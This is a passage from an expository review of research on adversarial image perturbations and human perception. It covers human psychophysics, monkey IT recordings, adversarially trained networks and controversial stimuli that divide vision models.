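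P(y | x) ∝ [P₁(y | x) × P₂(y | x) × … × P₁₀(y | x)]^(1/10),

where P₁(y | x) is the probability that the first network gives to category y for image x, and so on. If even one network gives "dog" a tiny probability, the whole product is tiny, so the perturbation has to work on all ten.

They also put a simulated retina in front of the networks. It blurred the image more towards the edges, as the eye does, to stop the perturbation from relying on detail that people couldn't see. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the 4/255 often used for photographs. People could see the perturbation, but Elsayed and colleagues judged it too small to change what the photograph showed to someone with time to look. They kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

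Thirty-eight people took part, and some judged more than one pair of categories. On each trial, a participant looked at a central cross, then saw an image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten masks followed for 20 milliseconds each, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to identify the object.

Adding any visible pattern could make an image harder to recognise, so the experiment needed a control. In some trials, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but the perturbation no longer lined up with the object. On two networks that they had not used to make the images, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed at most 1.5% of the networks' answers.

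People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with either the unaltered photograph or the flipped perturbation. The table shows how many participants were less accurate with the original perturbation.

| Pair | Participants | Lower than on unaltered photographs | Lower than with flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
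| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Many people did not show the effect. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, at least 22 of 35 people would do worse with the original version about 9% of the time by chance. The averages over all trials are stronger evidence. The difference from the flipped control was significant for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001), and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

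In another set of trials, neither available answer was correct. For example, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed an image of an airplane towards either "cat" or "dog", and people had to choose one of those two. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. People chose the intended category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, most often for spiders and snakes. If the perturbation had only made the image harder to see, they would have chosen it half the time. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

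These trials are the best evidence in the study that the perturbations carry information about the intended category. The error rates are harder to interpret, because a perturbation that lines up with a cat may hide the parts that distinguish it from a dog. The flipped perturbation covers different parts of the cat, so it doesn't rule this out. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up some edges, strengthened others and altered textures, but they did not test which of these changes affected people.

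They also did not compare brief and unlimited viewing in a controlled experiment. After inspecting the images themselves, they were convinced that people with enough time would generally not be fooled, and they offered two explanations. Recurrent processing might make people robust to adversarial images in general, or people might still be vulnerable to some adversarial images, but not to those made with networks that lack recurrent connections.

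### One dataset, and a version without a time limit

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments. The first is a new analysis of the 2018 data, so counting it as a replication would count the same people twice. According to the paper's data statement, it "was originally presented in Elsayed et al., 2018". It had 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 of them judging the three pairs, the same numbers as in 2018.

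The new analysis gives the size of the effect more clearly. On average, people made more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran an untimed version online with 50 new participants, using only cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, a gap of 4.6 points.

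That gap falls within the range for brief viewing, which weakens the claim that these images mislead people only when time is short. The two figures are not fully comparable, because one comes from a laboratory study of all three pairs and the other from an online study of one pair. Still, the untimed version allowed as much time as recurrent processing needed, and the effect remained. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may occur because the perturbation hides useful parts of the image, which would mislead people however long they looked.

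### Choosing between two perturbed images

The next three experiments used much smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and no time limit. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them just by recognising it. Six networks, again combined, were used to generate the perturbations.

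In experiment 2, the photograph already showed the named category, such as a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence that it was a cat, and the other lowered it. In experiment 3, the photograph showed something outside the named category. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. In experiment 4, one version might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others.

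Each design covers a weakness in another. People could have succeeded in experiment 2 by choosing the sharper image, if the perturbations happened to sharpen or blur the cat. In experiment 3, they might have chosen the version that looked more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they did not. Neither strategy would work in experiment 4, because the same two images appeared with both questions, so always choosing the sharper or more distorted one would help with one question and hurt with the other. The drawback of experiment 4 is that someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may not know what to look for.

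In all three experiments, people were more likely than chance to choose the image that the networks favoured. Averaged over the four perturbation budgets, the margin was 3 to 5 percentage points in experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in experiments 3 and 4. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every category tested. It was still statistically reliable at a budget of 2/255, so it did not depend on the large perturbations used in 2018.

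At that budget, people in experiment 4 followed the perturbation on 52% of trials. Each person completed 96 scored trials, or 24 at each budget if the trials were evenly divided. The average participant would then have followed the perturbation on about 12.5 of those 24 trials, compared with 12 expected from guessing. A difference this small is detectable only because hundreds of people took part.

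A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of the same kind of trial. To compare the two figures, suppose that an observer responds to the perturbation on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest. The observer's score is then

q + (1 − q)/2.

A score of 52% gives a q of 4%, and a score of 85.3% gives a q of about 71%. Inattention on some trials probably pulled some participants' scores towards 50%, but it is unlikely to explain much of so large a gap.

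People and networks also agreed somewhat on which images had the strongest effect. The correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used to make the images was 0.13 in experiment 2, 0.29 in experiment 3 and 0.18 in experiment 4. These values probably understate the relationship because the human measurements are noisy. The reported sample sizes imply that only about 24 people judged each pair of images, so people's measured bias on any one pair has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

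### Is a brain-like design responsible?

If the shared bias came from the features of convolutional networks that were modeled on the visual system, vision transformers should predict it less well, since their design was not based on that system. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two designs using networks trained on the same data, with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (86.3% for the convolutional networks and 86.6% for the transformers).

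They first repeated experiment 4 with each design. People followed the convolutional networks' perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the transformers' on 52.5%. Both figures were above chance, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.062). In experiment 5, about 400 people compared two versions of a photograph, one perturbed by each design towards the same category, and chose the version that looked more like that category. They clearly preferred the transformers' version.

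The transformers relied slightly more on shape (a shape bias of 46.9% against 41.7%), and their perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph. People were somewhat more likely to choose a perturbation with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out differences in brightness and contrast as an explanation.

Experiment 4 was convincing because the researchers could swap the question to cancel out a general preference for one kind of image. They could not do this in experiment 5 because both perturbations aimed at the same category. People may have chosen the transformers' version because it had more visible structure, whether or not that structure looked like a cat. Experiment 5 is therefore weaker evidence that transformers are closer to people than convolutional networks are, though it gives no reason to think the opposite.

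Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the shared bias comes mainly from the statistics of natural images. Certain subtle patterns tend to occur in pictures of cats, for example, and both people and networks may have learned to respond to them. The results fit this account, since two very different designs trained on the same photographs both predicted people's choices. But the experiments didn't vary the training data. A direct test would be to train one design on several image collections with different statistics, then check whether the effect on people changed.

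In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the simulated retina was important for influencing people. According to the methods section of the later work, adding it did not reliably produce a large increase in the bias, so imitating the eye does not seem to be essential.

### Can people guess the machine's label?

A related dispute concerns fooling images, which are synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels as objects even though they look like nothing in particular. For example, a network called one round golden blob a bagel. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named each pattern and asked them to guess the name. Choosing between the network's label and a random label from another image, people picked the network's 74% of the time.

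Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments of this kind, and also tested digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects with visible perturbations. In most cases, they reported how many people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that this measure makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data to find how often the average person agreed with the network. The table gives both measures.

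| Images and task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Patterns, name the image using 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Patterns like television static | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
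| Perturbed digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Perturbed three-dimensional objects | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The gap is widest when people choose from 48 labels. A person who matches the network on two of the 48 images is above chance despite disagreeing on the other 46. Counting everyone above chance, plus half of the people with exactly one match, would make about 45% of people guessing at random appear to agree with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images. Agreement also varied by image. In one of the experiments, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object they were labelled as.

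Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were recognising objects or eliminating unlikely labels. The network labelled one pattern, which contained a glowing orange curve, a volcano. People can easily guess "volcano" if the other options are nothing like the pattern, so the researchers made the alternatives a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, they picked it 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 ImageNet options with more than 99% confidence.

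Another of their experiments used new patterns resembling television static, made to fool either of two networks. People agreed with the networks at chance level, and no single image produced significantly more agreement than that. A further experiment used 20 images that ten networks labelled with high confidence and usually in the same way. When the alternative labels were for similar-looking objects, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. For these images, agreement among networks was therefore a poor predictor of agreement with people.

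Dujmović and colleagues also picked the similar-looking labels by hand, which probably lowered agreement, because a pattern with no clear object in it will fit several labels if the experimenter chooses them to fit. Random labels don't give a neutral measure of how much people agree with a network either, because they make the task easy. But the contrast in confidence does not depend on a neutral set of labels. The network gave "volcano" a much higher score than all the alternatives, while people found several of them about equally plausible.

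Zhou and Firestone similarly distinguish between looking like an object and being mistaken for it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, but a network that must choose a label cannot express the difference. They do not think most participants truly recognised the objects. Their results show that people can often see some of the features behind a network's answer, especially when there are few options. The more tightly controlled experiments show that seeing those features does not lead people to the same answer.

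Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could detect the tiny perturbations in the best-known adversarial images, such as a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. The 2023 experiments suggest that perturbations of even two pixel levels can faintly influence people. The panda's perturbation was less than one level, so many screens could not display it.

### How much agreement a small bias implies

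The perturbation experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same subtle patterns. If people were completely invariant to these perturbations, their choices in experiment 4 would have stayed at 50%. But people and networks differ in how much weight they give the perturbation relative to the object itself, and by enough to produce opposite answers. People made relatively few errors when they classified single images with perturbations of 16/255, while perturbations of this kind routinely change a network's label.

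Error consistency, measured by κ, would not reveal this shared sensitivity. Suppose a network mislabels all of 100 perturbed photographs and a person mislabels five. They are both wrong on five images and never both right, so they agree on 5% of the images. Their accuracies alone would produce the same agreement, so κ is 0. The person's five errors might all match the network's labels, but anyone relying on those labels would still get 95 answers that the person would reject.

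People can also share a small bias with a model and still differ from it greatly in other ways. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that perturbations can transfer to people when human and model perception correspond only in part, so transfer does not show that people and models draw category boundaries in the same places. For example, a person and a network might both treat a certain fur-like texture as slight evidence for "cat" and still disagree about most unusual cats.

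The bias could matter more for manipulation than for deciding whether to trust a model. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to notice in one person could be reliable across a large population. Their example is a politician's photograph altered to make the person seem more trustworthy. Their experiments tested only resemblance to objects and animals, so it is unknown whether perturbations can influence judgments of character. It is also unknown whether a 52% preference in a forced choice would affect any decision outside the laboratory.

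All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also worked on the 2023 one, and no independent group appears to have repeated either study with ordinary networks. The closest later work used an adversarially trained network, and images made to fool such networks can have much larger effects on people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), three team members labeled 2,629 small images that had fooled their network at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They were about 25% less accurate on average than on the original images. Some of the altered images clearly showed the wrong object, which misled most of the human judges as well as the network.

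## Small image changes designed by adversarially trained models

An adversarially trained network resists the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, so an attack has to alter the image differently to change the network's answer. This may explain why the images in Bartoldson and colleagues' test misled people so much more than images made with ordinary networks.

### Why the changes look like objects

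An attack moves the image in the direction that most changes the network's answer, so the perturbation shows which features the network relies on. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that a network can become robust only by changing the features it uses.

Suppose two features each separate cats from dogs perfectly in ordinary photographs. Head shape puts cats at +10 and dogs at −10, measured as L2 distance in the image, while a faint pixel pattern puts cats at +0.5 and dogs at −0.5. Standard training does not discourage a network from using the faint pattern, and an attacker can reverse that pattern with a change of size 1, which is too small for a person to notice.

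Now suppose engineers train the network on perturbed images with a budget of 3. The attack can always reverse the faint pattern, so a network that relied on it would get every perturbed image wrong. But the attack can only move a cat's head shape from +10 to +7, where the animal still clearly looks like a cat. So the network learns to use head shape. To change its answer after training, an attacker has to move the head shape by about 10, which visibly changes the animal.

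Adversarial training uses no human data, so a robust network could still rely on large features that people ignore. But there is some reason to expect overlap, because people also have to recognise objects through noise, blur and poor light, and so presumably depend on features that small disturbances cannot reverse.

### Moving people from one category to another

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with four versions of ResNet-50. One had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. All four had the same architecture, so any difference in how their perturbations affected people came from the training.

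Each image consisted of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each of its 224 × 224 pixels. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues focused on perturbations of up to 30, because random changes of that size do not stop people recognising objects. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image moves each number by about 20 on the usual 0–255 scale, less than the limit of 32 in the 2018 experiment.

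The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs or insects. For each photograph, the researchers made one perturbation that pushed the network away from the correct category and eight that each pushed it towards a different wrong category. They recruited 119 people online, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask and then chose among the nine categories. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, so the researchers could estimate how often each person answered at random and correct for it.

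When the network trained at a budget of 3 designed perturbations with a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When its perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The standard network's perturbations hardly disrupted people's answers and did not move them towards the target category.

The 60% result is better evidence than the 90% result that the network made the animal look like something else. If a perturbation only made the animal unrecognisable, people would guess, and eight in nine guesses (89%) would miss the original category. The 90% result alone therefore can't show whether the network made a dog look like another animal or only made it unrecognisable. Guessing can't explain why most people picked the new category that the perturbation was designed to produce.

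Gaziv and colleagues also tried simply blending the photograph with a random picture from the target category until the change reached the budget. Between two typical photographs, a budget of 30 allows a blend of roughly 23% of the second picture, which is then only faintly visible. Blending had almost no effect on people's choices at these budgets, so the changes designed with the robust network were much more effective for the same amount of change.

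The effect changed little as viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds. It therefore does not depend on interrupting people's visual processing, which the brief, masked viewing in 2018 was meant to do.

The effect also did not require starting with a familiar kind of photograph. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting images were pictures of the same nine categories from other sources, 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when they were random noise. For some targets, though, the images made from noise were not convincing pictures. The network could also push images towards animal categories it had not been trained to label, though less reliably. It had some success combining two categories, such as a frog and a bird, in one image.

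### How much training, and how close a match

Perturbations from the network adversarially trained at a budget of 1 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained at 3, and the network's own answers matched people's less well. Raising the training budget from 3 to 10 did not noticeably improve the match, and the perturbations disrupted people less for a given amount of change. The network trained at 3 was the most efficient at moving people to a chosen category, followed by the one trained at 10. The network trained at 1 was less efficient than blending, and the standard network was the least efficient.

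So more robustness helps only up to a point. This may be because of the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in networks built to withstand large changes. Three training budgets and one network design are too few to locate the best setting, which may differ for other designs. Networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel (L-infinity) were significantly worse at shifting people's judgments toward a target than those trained with a limit on the overall distance between images.

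Nobody can calculate the best attack on a person, so to make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that also wasn't used to create the perturbations. It had the same design and training as the network that was used, but different random starting values. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second network did for the same disruption.

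That gap is far smaller than the one for standard networks, but it still reduces agreement. If a perturbation of size 10 changes half of the second network's answers, it takes one of about 20 to change half of people's. At sizes between those two, the network gives many images a new label while people still give the old one.

### Small changes and single neurons

A year earlier, members of the same laboratory had found that neurons in IT are sensitive to much smaller changes than these. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT and asked how far a perturbation within a given budget could move each site's response. If r(x) is a site's response to image x, its sensitivity at budget ε is

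s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They averaged this over images and divided the result by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs so they could compare neurons with network units.

Finding the largest effect a perturbation can have on the neurons requires a model of them. Guo and colleagues fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the recordings, designed perturbations that changed its predictions as much as possible, showed them to the monkey, and refitted the model to the new responses. They repeated this over six days. At a perturbation budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Because the model was still imperfect, the measured effect is a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity.

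The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, which fits the usual view that primate vision is more robust than a standard network. But the sites were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks.

Perturbations could reverse a site's preferences. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a change of 2.5 made it respond as strongly to a dog as to a gauge. Across 17 sites, the average change needed was 4.0. With a change of 10, images from the sites' least preferred categories produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. These altered images usually did not look like the preferred category.

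People barely notice the smallest of these changes, which have an L2 size of 1. Changing one pixel from black to white is a larger change, with a size of 1.73. When 50 people judged whether two images shown one after the other were identical, they were right 51% of the time for changes of size 1, where guessing would give 50%. The same people were right 97.4% of the time when the two images were different photographs, so they were paying attention.

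Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that perception seems so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. They suggested that either recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons in IT or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox unless a few neurons in IT encode an object's category. They argue that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, and vice versa. Suppose the brain tells dogs from gauges by averaging evidence from 1,000 neurons. A perturbation designed to reverse one neuron's response would hardly change the average. On this view, the recordings show that information about category is spread across many neurons, but provide little evidence about how robust perception is.

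The general point is right, but the comment assumes that the monkey was not fooled. Nobody tested this, since the monkey only had to keep its eyes on a dot. The human test covers perturbations of size 1, not the larger ones that reversed the sites' preferences. Lonnqvist and colleagues want larger recordings and more weight on behaviour, because if category depends on a large population of neurons, recordings from a few dozen sites may miss much of what matters for recognition. The same concern applies to brain scores.

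### Steering neurons on purpose

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) moved from single neurons to small groups, aiming to raise the activity of chosen IT sites without changing that of the others. On the first day, they typically recorded ten sites in a monkey as it saw at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and used it to design a perturbation for each photograph in a new set. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and perturbed versions. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

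Let Δ be the list of changes in the sites' responses, and let u be the pattern of change the researchers want, scaled to length 1. The effect divides into two parts:

intended effect = Δ · u

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Dividing by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites, keeps the side effect comparable between small and large groups. Both measures are in units of the standard deviation (σ) of normal responses to photographs. A range of 4σ covers about 95% of those responses.

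In one example with seven sites, targeting a single site raised its response by an average of 5.4σ, and targeting two others raised theirs by 3.8σ and 3.5σ. For more general patterns, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ, which was 2.6 times the side effect for individual images. This ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers averaged the changes across images, because the side effects partly cancelled out. The method worked about as well on sequences of cropped photographs that imitated a person's gaze moving around a scene.

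The network predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. A simulation suggests that errors in fitting could cause a large shortfall like this, even if the network doesn't differ from the brain. When the researchers replaced the neurons with units from the network itself, so that the underlying network was exactly right, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times lower than predicted.

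The perturbed photographs looked nearly unchanged, although the study did not test how people or monkeys perceived them. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may produce similar perceptions. If so, a network can predict which image changes will alter a neuron's response even if those changes don't affect what a person would say about the image. The 2023 perturbations came from the same kind of network but targeted its category labels, and they had obvious effects on people.

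### Why equal predictions can give unequal control

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared how well standard and robust networks steer neurons, which neither of these other neural studies did. They recorded from two monkeys, in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to neural responses to 800 photographs, and the two predicted responses to other photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, which the network predicted would gradually raise a recording site's response from below its starting level to above it.

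At the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.86 for images from the robust network and 0.47 for images from the standard one. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network tended to alter the contours of faces, while the standard one altered local texture such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses to these images.

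The difference is large, but it comes from ten sites and two networks. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, summarised a larger study by the same group that covered five monkeys, ten networks and the areas V3, V4 and IT. Image changes designed by adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer consistently shifted neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites, so the advantage is not limited to convolutional networks. In the 2026 version from the Kempner Institute, the 11 target levels extend far beyond the neurons' responses to natural images. In that range, a model's good fit to responses to photographs gives little guarantee that its predictions will hold.

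*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network can predict a neuron's responses well and still fail to control them. Natural images vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as fine detail. If regression gives too much weight to a feature that hardly varies, it still predicts responses to natural images almost as well. But an algorithm that uses those weights to change the image will waste most of the change on that feature.

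For example, suppose a neuron's response equals the value of one image feature, a. Across photographs, a has a standard deviation of 1, while an irrelevant feature b has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A faulty fit predicts the response as a + 3b. If a and b are uncorrelated, this prediction still has a correlation of about 0.99 with the neuron's response. To raise the prediction as fast as possible, the algorithm changes b three times as much as a. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the prediction by √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, but the neuron's response by only 0.32.

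The same faulty model would correctly predict the effect of an image that changed a and left b alone. This matches a finding that Wang and colleagues set out to explain: some networks cannot design images that steer neurons but can predict which of another network's images will. It may also explain why the standard ResNet-50 in the 2023 experiment could label photographs well but could not design image changes that changed people's judgments. Adversarial training penalises reliance on features like b because an attacker can shift them with small changes to the image.

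Other evidence links robustness to a closer match with the brain, though not consistently. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) cites work by Muzellec and Kar showing that brain activity predicts units in adversarially trained networks better than units in other networks, so adversarially trained networks have fewer features that the brain lacks. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well networks matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images. But Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training did not bring networks' decisions closer to those decoded from monkeys.

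### Are people fooled, or has the image changed?

Gaziv and colleagues describe their 2023 image changes as "wormholes" that take a person from seeing one category to seeing a distant one, though the pixels change only slightly. On this description, an altered photograph of a dog is still a picture of a dog, which people misperceive as, say, a bird. Another reading is that the photograph has become a picture of a bird, and people are right to call it one.

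The size of the budget supports the second reading. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of only 19. Guo and colleagues cite them as concluding that fooling people is trivial with a budget above 20, because an editor can paste in another object. Pasting would not always be so easy. If two photographs differ by 130 in total, spread evenly, a budget of 30 is enough to replace only about 5% of the picture. A small bird in the corner of a photograph of a large dog would probably leave most people answering "dog". But the comparison shows that a change of 30 can alter what a picture depicts even when the change in pixels is small.

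The results for random noise support the same interpretation. There was no animal in the noise to misperceive, so people who chose the target were reporting what the pattern most resembled. Viewing time had no clear effect, which also fits, since a misleading first impression should fade as people look longer. But eight-tenths of a second is still short, and people had to choose one of nine animals. Someone who saw a dog with odd, feathery patches might have answered "bird" without believing the picture showed one. Asking people to name the images in their own words, with unlimited time, would help distinguish these cases.

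The two readings have different consequences for someone relying on a model. If the picture has really changed, the robust network is right to change its label, and its agreement with people is ordinary agreement about what an image shows. The images would then not count as adversarial, since a person's label changes too. If people are being fooled, they share a weakness with the network, and having a person check its answers would offer little protection against such images. Both readings can be true of the same image, since an altered photograph may look exactly like a bird and still mislead everyone about which animal was photographed.

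On either reading, the agreement is partial. At a budget of 30, people still chose something other than the target about 40% of the time, and the network's answer changes at much smaller budgets than people's answers do. People also recognise robust networks' metamers less often than photographs, and robust networks can place category boundaries differently from people. The search also tests people only on changes that alter the network's answer, so it cannot find a change that would make every person see the dog as a bird while the network still classified it as a dog.

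## Images on which models disagree, judged by people

Comparing two networks can expose disagreements with people that a search using only one network misses. If one network labels an image a dog and another labels it a bird, at least one of them must disagree with people, whatever people see. Researchers call such an image a controversial stimulus.

### Why ordinary photographs are a weak test

Two accurate models rarely disagree, because they can give different labels only to images that at least one of them gets wrong. The share of images on which they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their error rates. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tested two classifiers of handwritten digits with error rates of 0.24% and 0.47%, which could differ on at most 0.71% of the standard test images. A random sample of 100 test images would contain, on average, fewer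 than one that could show which classifier is more like a person.

Accuracy doesn't show how humanlike a network is, because a network can label images correctly from cues that people don't rely on, such as the water around a boat. Golan and colleagues point out that a less accurate network may therefore be more like a person, but the more accurate one would score higher on a test with similar photographs.

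In *Let's disagree to agree*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) collected 1,355 vision models and calculated how often pairs of them gave the same label to each photograph in two test sets. Only a minority of photographs divided the models strongly, though some of these divided models at every level of accuracy. Researchers can pick out such photographs without knowing the correct labels. But even well-chosen photographs resemble the ones the models learned from, and a flexible model can match people's labels on them without working as people do. Golan and colleagues therefore synthesized their images.

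### Searching for a disagreement

The search needs a score that is high only when the two models confidently choose different labels. For labels a and b, a simple version is

c(x) = min{ P₁(a | x), P₂(b | x) },

where P₁(a | x) is the probability that model 1 gives to label a for image x. Because the score is the smaller of the two probabilities, both have to be high. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 score 0.30, while 0.80 and 0.80 score 0.80. Golan and colleagues allowed their models to detect several digits in one image, or none, so their full score also required each model to reject the other's label. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score, much as one does when making a metamer.

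A controversial stimulus doesn't need a perturbation budget, as an adversarial perturbation does, because people judge the finished image. Their answers always contradict at least one of the models and may contradict both. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte describes images that one model labels a 3 and another a 7, but that look like nothing to people.

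### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues first compared nine digit classifiers. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. A second experiment used seven classifiers that sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats, horses and trucks. Sixty people took part, in two groups that each saw a different set of 420 controversial images.

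Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. A generative classifier learns what images in each category look like, then favours the category most likely to have produced the image. The best-known generative model for digits did not scale to photographs, so the second experiment used a hybrid that had learned both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is. The table gives, for some of the models, the average correlation between the model's probabilities and each person's ratings.

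| Images | Model | Ordinary images | Controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discriminative (small VGG) | 0.919 | 0.434 |
| Digits | Robust, L-infinity | 0.890 | 0.459 |
| Digits | Robust, L2 | 0.887 | 0.565 |
| Digits | Generative | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Photographs | Discriminative (VGG-16) | 0.894 | 0.166 |
| Photographs | Discriminative (Wide-ResNet) | 0.795 | 0.162 |
| Photographs | Robust, L-infinity | 0.696 | 0.340 |
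| Photographs | Robust, L2 | 0.622 | 0.337 |
| Photographs | Hybrid | 0.827 | 0.351 |

The discriminative and robust models score about the same on ordinary digits, but their scores differ more on controversial ones. The generative model and the hybrid matched people best across all the images in their respective experiments, though neither predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did. When the generative digit model was one of the two models that disagreed, the image almost always showed a digit that people could recognise, usually the one this model had picked. Images that divided two ordinary discriminative networks mostly showed nothing recognisable, even when one of the networks had also trained on letters, scrambled digits and scraps of photographs as examples of non-digits.

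Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include generative inference, and Kriegeskorte now considers it important for perception. The digit results support this fairly well. The generative model kept its advantage when the researchers gave the discriminative approach a separate network for each digit, or features learned from photographs, and when they started the search for controversial images (those on which models disagree) from real digits. But about 88% of the images in each experiment were controversial, so the overall ranking mostly reflects those. On ordinary digits, the generative model did worse than the discriminative ones, which a true model of human vision would not do.

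The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. The hybrid had the same design as the Wide-ResNet and did much better on controversial images, but it also refined its representation of each image in 20 steps before answering. Its training also makes a network more resistant to adversarial perturbations, and the hybrid did not do significantly better on controversial images than the robust networks. The gain could therefore come from generative learning, robustness or the refinement. People's ratings in this experiment recorded faint resemblance as well as recognition, because Golan and colleagues asked them to give at least 25% to any category that an image brought to mind. They did this because some participants in a pilot had rated every synthetic image as empty.

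### A different winner for different faces

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) applied the method to similarity judgments in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They trained six networks with the same design on different tasks, including naming people, naming objects, reconstructing images, and working out the shape, texture, pose and lighting of a computer-generated face. In all, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked.

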